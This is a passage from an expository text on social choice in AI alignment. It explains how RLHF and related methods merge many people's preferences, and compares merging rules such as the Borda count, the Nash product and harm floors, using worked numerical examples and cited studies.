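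They could tell the robot to give Ann the whole cake if it looks red and Ben the whole cake if it looks green. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this, so both prefer it to sharing the cake, which is worth 20 to each. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum won't do this. If Ann's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it cuts the cake in half whatever the colour. If her weight is above 2/3, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below 1/3, Ben always does.

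Critch proves that a policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, only if it uses each person's own beliefs to calculate their expected utility and adjusts their weights like this:

new weight ∝ original weight × probability the person gave to what the machine has observed

If the weights start equal, a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben, so Ann gets the cake. If Ann and Ben had the same beliefs, the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The result doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, because the robot doesn't apply a single set of beliefs to everyone's utility. It acts like someone who is unsure whether Ann is right about the world and her wishes are the ones that matter, or Ben is right and his wishes are.

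Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this rule in a simulated world where an agent crosses a frozen lake. One person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five goes wrong. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent set off towards goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. By then the second person's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value. On slippery ice, the agent's first move went wrong. The first person had thought this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

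The arithmetic resembles Pitis's, with probabilities in place of discount factors, but people have different reasons to accept it. Ben knows from the start that his impatience will reduce his influence, and he accepts this because he cares little about the years in which it happens. When two people differ in beliefs, each expects to predict better than the other and so gain influence. One of them will lose influence instead, and Desai and colleagues note that this person may be tempted to stop cooperating.

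The cake agreement is suspicious for the same reason as the duel, because no shared belief would make both Ann and Ben prefer it to half a cake each. Ann needs the chance of red to be above 2/3, and Ben needs it to be below 1/3. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which makes it easier to treat the agreement as a fair contract. Such an arrangement is harder to defend when a system serves people who never agreed to bet. A government that weighted its citizens this way would gradually stop serving those who are badly informed, even if their needs had not changed.

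Even if Ann and Ben are willing to cooperate, the rule doesn't determine their starting weights. Giving Ben no weight is also Pareto optimal, so they would have to bargain over the weights. Critch also leaves open how to stop them from misreporting their beliefs and utilities while they bargain.

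## What happens when one reward function is fitted to many people's judgments

RLHF merges people's value functions by fitting one reward function to many people's judgments. Developers who train chatbots seldom bargain over how much each person's wishes should count, as Ann and Ben would have to before sharing a robot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which merging rule RLHF amounts to. The rule depends on which answers people compare, how the developer cleans the data and what form the reward function can take, all of which look like technical details.

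### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and human annotators say which of two answers they prefer.
2. The developer pools the comparisons, ignoring who made them.
3. The developer fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the pool, as if one slightly erratic person had made every choice.
4. The developer trains the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

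If training works perfectly, the last step gives

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(k × reward)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The fitted rewards then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the original model gave both answers equally often and k is 10, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. A modest majority among the annotators has become near-unanimity in the model's answers.

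Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer answer B by 10 units, measured on a common scale. Averaged over everyone, the gain from B is 4.0 and the gain from A is 0.6, so a utilitarian would choose B. But if people always pick the answer they value more, the comparisons record only the direction of each preference. The pooled comparisons are the same as if both groups cared equally, so the fitted reward favours A.

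Erratic choices reveal a little more about how strongly people prefer an option, because they choose it more often when the preference is stronger. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the first group picks A only 73% of the time, while the second almost always picks B. A then wins only 44% of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted reward favours B. A higher β makes choices less erratic, and above about 1.6, A wins again. The merged function can therefore depend on how erratically people choose, even when their values stay the same.

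### The pooled fit as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward function, such as who the annotator is. It proves that a Bradley–Terry reward function fitted to judgments with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward function that can give each answer any value.

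In the best fit, the answer that wins more often in the data has the higher reward, because predicted win rates match actual ones and an answer's predicted win rate rises with its reward. The rates match because if an answer won more often than its reward predicted, raising that reward would improve the fit.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against the other two, on average | Fitted reward |
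|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B. This isn't clearly a mistake, since 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics say it can reward blandness.

The result is more troubling because it depends on how common C is among the sampled answers. If A and B are equally common and C makes up less than a fifth of the sample, A gets the highest reward instead. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and this repetition can change which human preference prevails. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Procaccia and colleagues that reduces this effect by giving less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. Someone must still decide which answers count as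 near-duplicates.

Cleaning the data can also change which answer ranks first. Developers often replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count, ranking answers by how many others they beat by a majority. A beats both of the others, so it now comes first.

The Borda count is also a kind of normalisation. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when people choose without error, it replaces each person's value for an answer with that answer's percentile in the person's ranking, and averages the percentiles. This avoids comparing people's units, but it discards most of the information about how much they care.

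They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well-off and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority badly need the information, but training on everyone's comparisons leads the chatbot to leave it out.

The fit does rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are also independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a technical condition holds. In the Pell Grant case, the distributions differ because people disagree far more about the grant than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from error-free pooled comparisons, so better fitting alone won't solve the problem.

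Annotators can also gain by lying, as Ann could when a Borda count decided the holiday.

Hidden context need not come from differences between people. In one public dataset, annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted rewards to each part and to the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

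| Comparisons used | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary fit | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious fit | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious fit estimates a range of values for each answer and scores the answer by the bottom of that range. It penalises answers on which the two standards conflict, without using information about which standard each annotator applied. The experiment tested only the reward functions, not chatbots trained on them. A merged function also shouldn't always be cautious. In the Pell Grant case, the answer people disagree about most has the higher average utility.

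### How much welfare the fit can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost by relying on comparisons. An alignment method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that comparisons are unlimited.

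If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the distortion of RLHF is at most D²:

| β | How often people pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, D | Upper bound for RLHF, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
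| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example with β = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. But people's choices between any two answers split almost exactly evenly. Adjusting the 20% slightly makes the split exactly even, so nothing in the data shows which answer is special.

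This loss comes from the question people were asked, so it affects any method that uses the same data. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural conditions, two are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. The time people take to choose may also show how strongly they prefer one option.

RLHF adds a loss of its own. As β grows, its worst case is at least about β, or twice the unavoidable minimum. The penalty for drifting can make things much worse, as in this example with β = 5:

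| Answer | Value to 97% of people | Value to 3% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

A wins about 71% of direct comparisons with B. But against C, B wins 3.6% of the time and A wins 3.2%, because the minority strongly prefer B to C. If C appears in the data 200 times as often as either of the others, the comparisons with C mostly determine the fitted rewards, and B gets a higher reward than A. This does no harm if the model can give answer C. But if the original model almost never gives C, the penalty for moving away from that model can prevent training from making C common, and the model learns to give B instead of A.

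Gölz and colleagues prove that with the penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and can be unbounded if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the pairwise preferences without fitting a reward, achieves the best possible distortion guarantee even with the penalty. These are worst cases, and real populations may lose far less, but a developer can't work out the actual loss from the pooled comparisons alone.

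### Majority cycles in training data

No reward function can follow a majority cycle like the one among the three travellers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair whenever there is no cycle. With three answers, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle.

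Cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, even if the number of annotators does not. Liu and colleagues assume at least three annotators, each of whom independently draws a complete ranking of the answers at random. All rankings may be equally likely, or some answers may tend to rank higher, as long as no answer's advantage exceeds a fixed limit. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where n is the number of answers and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

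One cycle among many answers is a weak failure, though. A hundred answers contain 161,700 sets of three, and the theorem's conclusion holds if just one of them is cyclic. The theorem doesn't establish how many majority preferences the best reward function would contradict, and real annotators may agree far more than people whose rankings are random.

Cycles also leave a utilitarian reward possible, since a sum of people's value functions is always coherent.

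A more detailed reward function doesn't remove a cycle in people's preferences. In RLHF, the features a reward function uses are usually numbers that a language model computes from each answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the error of a fitted reward into two parts. The first comes from answers that the features can't distinguish, and the second from preferences that no reward based on those features can match.

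Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these proportions, the reward would have to fall by ln 2 from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same reward. It does so even if the features can't distinguish A from C, so in this case better features only move the error from the first part to the second.

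In tests on joke ratings, sushi preferences and judgments of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error with an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone can't explain why adding more features raised the error, because a reward function that can take any form need not depend on the extra ones. The increase presumably comes from limits on the reward function or on training.

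### Rewards that overrule everyone

When everyone prefers answer A to answer B, the Borda count always ranks A above B. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a fitted reward function can fail to do this if it has to be a weighted sum of features. They assume that everyone ranks every answer and that each person's own ranking comes from such a sum. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry fit and a wide class of other methods that minimise a convex penalty for wrong predictions. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof uses an incorrect value, but they say the theorem holds once it is corrected.

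Suppose the only features are length and warmth. For 60% of people, an answer's value is its length plus its warmth. The other 40% want answers to be short and don't care about warmth. Fitting a reward to all six pairs of answers gives:

| Answer | Length | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 | 0.514 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 60 | −60 | 0.274 |
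| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.005 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.001 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but C gets the higher reward. People split 60 to 40 on each of the other five pairs, and the fitted reward function matches those splits mainly by giving length a positive weight. C is slightly longer than D, so it scores higher. Ranking C and D correctly would improve the fit very little, because the two answers are so similar.

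The problem comes from the fitting method, not from merging itself. Averaging people's own weights gives 0.2 for length and 0.6 for warmth, so D scores 1.2 and C scores 0.2. Any sum of people's value functions with positive weights would also rank D above C, as the Pareto condition requires. A suitable linear reward therefore exists, but the fitting method produces a different one even with perfect data.

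The harm in this example is tiny because C and D are almost the same answer. Ge and colleagues also use near-identical answers in their proof, so their theorem shows that a fitted reward function can rank two answers in the opposite order from everyone, but it doesn't show that this happens when much is at stake.

### Changing the reward, the data or the rule

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward function is not guaranteed to prevent the failure. It can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with two features and three people. It can also occur when the reward is a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters have a suitable limit.

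The polynomial proof fixes the degree first, then constructs a set of answers on which a reward of that degree violates a unanimous preference. It uses 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. If the answers are fixed first, a flexible enough reward could give each one its own score and so respect every unanimous preference. But developers need rewards that also work for new answers, so they can't just fit each answer separately.

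Hollender and Kraiczy recover the Pareto condition for linear rewards by changing the data instead. Under suitable assumptions, the condition holds even for pairs of answers that nobody compared, if the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point in all directions equally often. In the example, A and B differ by about 108 points and C and D by about 2, which is partly why the second pair has little influence on the fit. Real data would meet these requirements only approximately. The fit can also still violate *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires it to agree with the majority on every pair if some available reward does.

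Another option is to replace the fit with a voting rule. Ge and colleagues adapt the Copeland rule by filling places in the ranking one at a time. Their rule considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce, and it never puts an answer above one that everyone prefers to it (the Pareto condition). It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of linear programs the rule has to solve grows with the square of the number of answers. The guarantee depends on each person's ranking coming from a linear reward. Otherwise, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference. For example, if three answers score 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, no linear reward can put the middle one first, even if everybody likes it best.

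Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a separate correction to each answer's linear reward. They then look for the smallest total correction that makes the reward follow every unanimous preference and, if the majority preferences contain no cycles, every majority preference. If there are cycles, they ignore enough majority preferences to break them, but never a unanimous one.

These corrections exist only for answers in the data, so the linear part alone would score a chatbot's new answers, and it has no guarantee. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also penalise the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset about deliberation, the resulting linear reward violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

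Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, so the Pareto condition may seldom apply to them. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward function that violated the condition could then give a higher score to an answer that was both less helpful and more harmful.

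## Merging rules other than the plain sum

Averaging people's weights gives a merged function that never overrules a unanimous preference. Some rules that don't add utilities share this advantage. For example, a city could multiply its residents' utilities together or rank plans by how well the worst-off resident does.

### The sum, the product and the minimum

Suppose Ann and Ben are considering three plans. Each number is a person's gain over what that person would have if the two of them failed to agree:

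| Plan | Ann | Ben | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 11 | 24 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

The last three columns come from three different merging rules:

- Sum: W(x) = Σ uᵢ(x)
- *Nash product*: W(x) = Π uᵢ(x), all the utilities multiplied together
- Maximin: W(x) = min uᵢ(x), the utility of the worst-off person

The sum puts A first, the product puts B first and maximin puts C first. The mathematician John Nash proposed the product in 1950 as the solution to a bargaining problem. Whether the product rises or falls depends on the proportional change in each person's gain. Moving from A to B cuts Ann's gain by a third but triples Ben's, so the product doubles. Moving from B to C halves Ann's gain and raises Ben's by only a third, so the product falls.

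*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) presents all three rules as members of one family, which economists usually write as

W(x) = Σ uᵢ(x)^(1−α) / (1−α)

where α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 this is the sum. At α = 1 we would be dividing by zero, so a sum of logarithms takes its place, and this ranks plans exactly as the product does. As α grows, the lowest utility comes to dominate the total and the ranking approaches maximin. In the table, A wins until α reaches about 0.42, B wins from there to about 2.9, and C wins above that.

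The rules also require different information. If we multiply Ben's numbers by ten, the sum switches to C and maximin switches to A. B still has the highest product, because every plan's product grows tenfold. So the product doesn't require a common unit, which is a considerable advantage because one is hard to find.

But the product does need a meaningful zero. If we add 10 to each of Ben's numbers, the sum's ranking doesn't change, but the product's top choice switches to A. The larger numbers mean that a failure to agree would hurt Ben more, and as a result the product favors the plan he likes least. This may be a good prediction of how a negotiation would go, since people with poor alternatives have less bargaining power, but it doesn't seem fair to Ben. Residents of a city or users of a chatbot also never negotiated, so somebody has to decide what their zero is.

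Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule other than a weighted sum violates at least one of his conditions on lotteries. Suppose Ann and Ben can either have a utility of 4 each for certain, or toss a coin that gives 9 to one of them and 1 to the other. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. The expected product of their utilities is 9 for the toss and 16 for the certain option, so a system that maximised it would choose the certain option even though both prefer the toss. If the system multiplied their expected utilities instead, the toss would score 25 and the system would choose it. But once the coin had landed, the product would be 9 either way, and the system would switch back to 4 each if it could. Maximin has the same problems with this choice.

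### Merging weights with ℓp-regression

*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) also offers a range of rules from utilitarian to egalitarian, but it merges descriptions of what people value instead of utilities from particular plans. One of its two case studies uses the European Values Study. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) returns to this case with the study's 2017 survey of 36 countries. It associates religious respondents with the value "religiosity" and the others with "permissiveness", and gives each country its own value system.

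The merging method is ℓp-regression, a generalisation of ordinary least squares. When there is only one number to merge, it picks the s that minimises

Σ |sᵢ − s|^p

where sᵢ is country i's number. A higher p makes large disagreements count for more. Suppose five countries give religiosity weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, with the rest of each country's weight going to permissiveness:

| p | Merged weight | Total distance from the five countries | Largest distance |
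|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 (the median) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.34 (the mean) | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.47 |
| ∞ | 0.50 (halfway between the extremes) | 1.60 | 0.40 |

As p rises, the merged weight moves away from the typical country and towards the outlier. This increases the total disagreement but reduces the largest disagreement between any one country and the merged weight.

The utilitarian end of this range is p = 1, which gives the median, the point with the smallest total distance. Summing the countries' value functions gives a different result. If each country values an outcome by a weighted sum, adding up the five functions gives religiosity its average weight of 0.34, which is the result for p = 2. The median maximises total welfare only if each country's loss is proportional to the distance between its weights and the merged ones, but in practice a small difference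 in weights may change many decisions or none.

The merged weight at the egalitarian end depends only on the two most extreme countries. If the last country claimed a weight of 1 instead of 0.9, the merged weight would rise to 0.55, so the country would gain by exaggerating. The median would stay at 0.2.

### Which rule people favour

Moore and colleagues tested whether people prefer the sum or the product. They recruited American adults on Mechanical Turk and kept the 646 of 3,239 who passed a test on reading charts. Participants read about health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size by shortening waits or journeys, lengthening lives, or cutting the cost of a visit. They then chose the "best compromise" from three proposals.

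In one example, one proposal saves each of three groups $51 a visit, while another saves two of them $101 and the third $1. The second proposal ranks higher if the savings are added, by 203 to 153, but the first ranks higher if they are multiplied, by 132,651 to 10,201.

Some participants also saw charts. In one chart, the area of the bars represented the sum. In another, the volume of a box represented the product. There were 102 participants in each condition, and these are their choices in the cases where the two rules disagreed:

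| Charts shown | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Chose the third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |

People preferred the product to the sum by a wide margin in every condition. The margin was largest when they saw the chart designed to make the sum visible, so the charts don't seem to have created the preference. The charts probably helped people understand the question, since when both rules led to the same proposal, 64–76% of answers with charts matched it, compared with only 42% without.

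Participants also preferred the product to maximin where the two gave different answers. This fits earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, in which people chose raising the total over helping the worst-off person. A sum with a penalty for inequality is harder to rule out. Moore and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 (the plain sum) to 1 (only inequality matters), and people preferred the product's choice wherever it differed from the penalized sum's. But with penalties of 0.2 and 0.3, the two rules never differed in the scenarios tested, so people may have been using a sum with a moderate penalty.

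The sum and the product usually lead to the same choice. They disagreed in 17% of scenarios with random numbers, but in only 0.7% of comparisons that Moore and colleagues built from the Moral Machine's country averages. One of the comparisons where they disagreed merged the preferences of Italy, Colombia, the United Arab Emirates, Panama and Slovenia. The sum put most weight on saving more characters, and the product on saving humans over animals.

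These results are weaker evidence against utilitarianism than they seem, because the participants saw dollars, minutes, days and years, while a utilitarian adds up utilities. Moore and colleagues note that multiplying outcomes is equivalent to adding their logarithms. So a utilitarian who thinks that each extra dollar matters less than the one before could also choose $51 for everyone. To tell whether people reject adding utilities or just assume diminishing returns, an experiment would have to describe gains in welfare, with any diminishing returns already included, and it's doubtful that people can think clearly about welfare in that form.

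Which proposal has the larger product also depends on where we start counting. If we included $100 that each group had already saved from an earlier reform, the unequal proposal would have the larger product, about 4.1 million compared with 3.4 million. The word "compromise" may have mattered too, since someone could think that $51 each is the best compromise and still think that the other proposal would do more good.

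If a better experiment found the same thing, that would be some evidence that the product is the right rule. Philosophers often argue for a merging rule from their own intuitions about a few cases, and the intuitions of several hundred people about many cases are better evidence of the same kind. People may also be more willing to accept decisions from a rule they find fair. But the participants judged only outcomes that were certain, and some who favoured the product might change their minds on learning that it can go against Ann and Ben's shared wish to toss a coin.

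### Merging rules on four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compare merging rules in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, using people's choices about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, the Moral Machine's trolley problems and answers from AI models. The food data come from only 19 people involved in a food charity, while 2,387 annotators judged the AI answers. The researchers described the options by 5 to 20 features and used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a separate set of weights to each person's choices.

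They measure a person's welfare by how much better a system's decisions are than a coin toss between the two options, judged by that person's own weights. Suppose every decision is between one patient who would gain ten more years of life and another who has two more dependents, and the system always picks the first. Compared with a coin toss, it averages five more years of life and one fewer dependent per decision. Ann values a year at 0.2 and a dependent at 0.5, so she gains 5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5. Ben values a year at 0.1 and a dependent at 1, so he loses 0.5, since 5 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.5.

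Wojtowicz and colleagues call the pair (5, −1) the system's *impact*. Everyone's welfare is a weighted sum of its components, so a designer can look for the best achievable impact and then work out which model would produce it. This is much easier than searching through the models directly, because welfare isn't a linear function of a model's parameters. The paper compares four ways of choosing the impact:

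- Utilitarian optimum: average everyone's weights and always choose the option that scores higher.
- RLHF: fit one set of weights to the pooled comparisons.
- Random dictatorship: for each decision, pick a person at random and do what that person would choose.
- Harm floors: maximise total welfare, but don't let anyone's welfare fall below a set limit.

RLHF turns out to be closely related to random dictatorship. If training and use involve the same mix of questions, the fitted model has the same impact as asking a random annotator each time and following the answer. (This applies to a model that answers in the fitted proportions. Strong training for reward, which turned a 60% majority into 98% of answers, would give the majority more than its share.)

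The attraction of random dictatorship is that nobody gains by lying about their preferences. A person's report matters only when that person is picked, and then the truth serves them best. Under the utilitarian optimum, people can gain influence by exaggerating. The disadvantage is that random dictatorship, like pooled comparisons made without error, ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can make the loss of welfare as bad as we like when a few people care a lot and most people mildly disagree with them. They then measured the loss in the four domains:

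| Domain | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average gap between majority and minority | Accuracy of each person's weights on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| AI answers | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The losses are relative to the utilitarian optimum. A gap of 66 points means an average split of 83 to 17. As the gap shrinks, a random person is more likely to be in the minority, and the loss grows.

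According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, people disagree on direction in the trolley problems and the AI answers, meaning that some want a feature that others would rather avoid. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on direction but differ in how much weight they give each feature. This distinction doesn't predict the losses very well, since the loss from random dictatorship is larger in the food data than in the AI answers. People who agree on direction can still choose differently, as when Ann spared the child and Ben spared the two old people.

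### What the fitted magnitudes mean

We also can't read the magnitudes as strength of preference, because Bradley–Terry weights partly reflect how consistently people choose, and because the fitting method penalises large weights, which usually shrinks the weights of people who answered fewer questions. So the "utilitarian optimum" maximises total welfare only if every difference in magnitude is a real difference in how much people care, and the losses in the table depend on the same assumption.

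The trolley figures are especially doubtful because the weights predict new choices correctly only 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the weights can make people seem to disagree more than they do, which would inflate the loss from random dictatorship. The kidney weights are much better. Participants changed their answers on 6.9% of repeated questions, so no model of an individual could get more than 93.1% of those questions right. The linear model got 89.9%.

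Wojtowicz and colleagues also added a squared term for each feature, in case people's values weren't linear. This improved the predictions for kidneys but made them worse for food and trolley problems, where there were too few answers per person to fit the extra terms. Using the linear weights when the quadratic ones were correct would reduce total welfare by about 1% in the kidney data, and by at most 4% in any domain.

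### Floors on individual harm

Under the utilitarian optimum, RLHF and random dictatorship, some of the AI annotators ended up worse off than if the system had tossed a coin. A harm floor prevents this by giving anyone who would otherwise fall below it just enough extra weight to reach it. The result still maximises a weighted sum, but the weights depend on who is in the group and which decisions the system will face, whereas Harsanyi's conditions require fixed weights.

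The designer can set the floor in several ways. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than they would with coin tosses. The floor can also let each person lose at most a given fraction, such as 5%, of the most they could gain. If everyone's floor is set at the highest level the system can guarantee to all of them, the rule becomes maximin, and the utilitarian sum is used only to choose among the plans that reach that level.

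Floors can lower average welfare. If the kidney decision is the only one the system makes, a floor of zero for both Ann and Ben forces it to toss a coin, because favouring either patient would harm Ann or Ben. With more kinds of decisions, it could make up Ben's loss in other decisions. Among the AI annotators, average welfare fell as the floor got closer to zero. Most of this loss came from a few annotators whose floors were binding, and removing one of them would have made everyone else better off.

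The people whose protection leaves everyone else worst off may be exactly the minority that the floor is for, or their weights may just be badly estimated. When Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's effect on everyone else from two random halves of the AI data, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. So we can't be confident about which annotators really make the others worse off.

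Whoever chooses the weights and floors in a merging rule has a lot of power. RLHF has the same problem, because the developer decides whose preferences count by choosing which annotators to hire.

### A value system for each group

Another response to disagreement is to look for several shared value systems instead of a single merged function. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, for example, looks for communities of European countries that converge on shared value systems. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) learns several value systems from people's preferences and assigns each person to one of them.

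Like the earlier work on firefighters and drivers, the method learns a shared reward for each value from comparisons of trajectories and assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean. Unlike that work, it also uses people's overall preferences between trajectories to learn one set of weights for each group. It then trains a separate policy for each group.

The number of groups could be anything from one to the number of people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which developed the approach for one-off decisions, uses two measures to choose it. *Representativeness* is how often, on average, people's own choices agree with the value system of their group. *Conciseness* is how often the two most similar value systems disagree with each other. More groups usually raise the first and lower the second, so the 2026 method looks for the lowest value of

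(1 − representativeness) / conciseness

Suppose with two groups, the value systems get 10% of people's choices wrong and disagree on half of all pairs. The score is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With four groups, the errors fall to 6%, but the two most similar systems disagree on only 10% of pairs, so the score rises to 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. Two groups are better by this measure because the extra groups mostly duplicate each other.

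Sorting people by their preferences should describe them better than sorting them by country, because country explains little of the variation in economic preferences. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the 2026 method on simulated societies in two environments, and such tests can't show that real people fall into a few distinct groups. As in Seror's grocery data, the group a person is assigned to may also depend a good deal on the sorting rule. And each group's value system still merges the values of its members, so it may serve unusual members badly.

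Separate value systems work best when each person can have a separate result. A chatbot can give Ann a blunt answer and Ben a gentle one. But a hospital with one kidney can give it to only one patient, even if groups disagree about who should get it, and a city can't build a road on a piece of land and also keep it as a park. Even separate results can affect other people. If Ann's group wants a navigation system that saves time regardless of pollution, Ben still breathes the exhaust from their cars.

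Decisions like these still require merging the groups' value systems, which raises the same questions about units, weights and rules. Merging groups also requires deciding how to account for their size. If one group has 90 members and another has 10, giving the groups equal weight gives each member of the smaller one nine times as much influence. Weighting groups by size avoids this, and with the sum, the result is close to merging everyone's functions directly. The product can also account for size by raising each group's utility to the power of its share of the population. Learning the groups first makes the disagreement easier to see and leaves fewer functions to merge, but it doesn't settle who should get the kidney.
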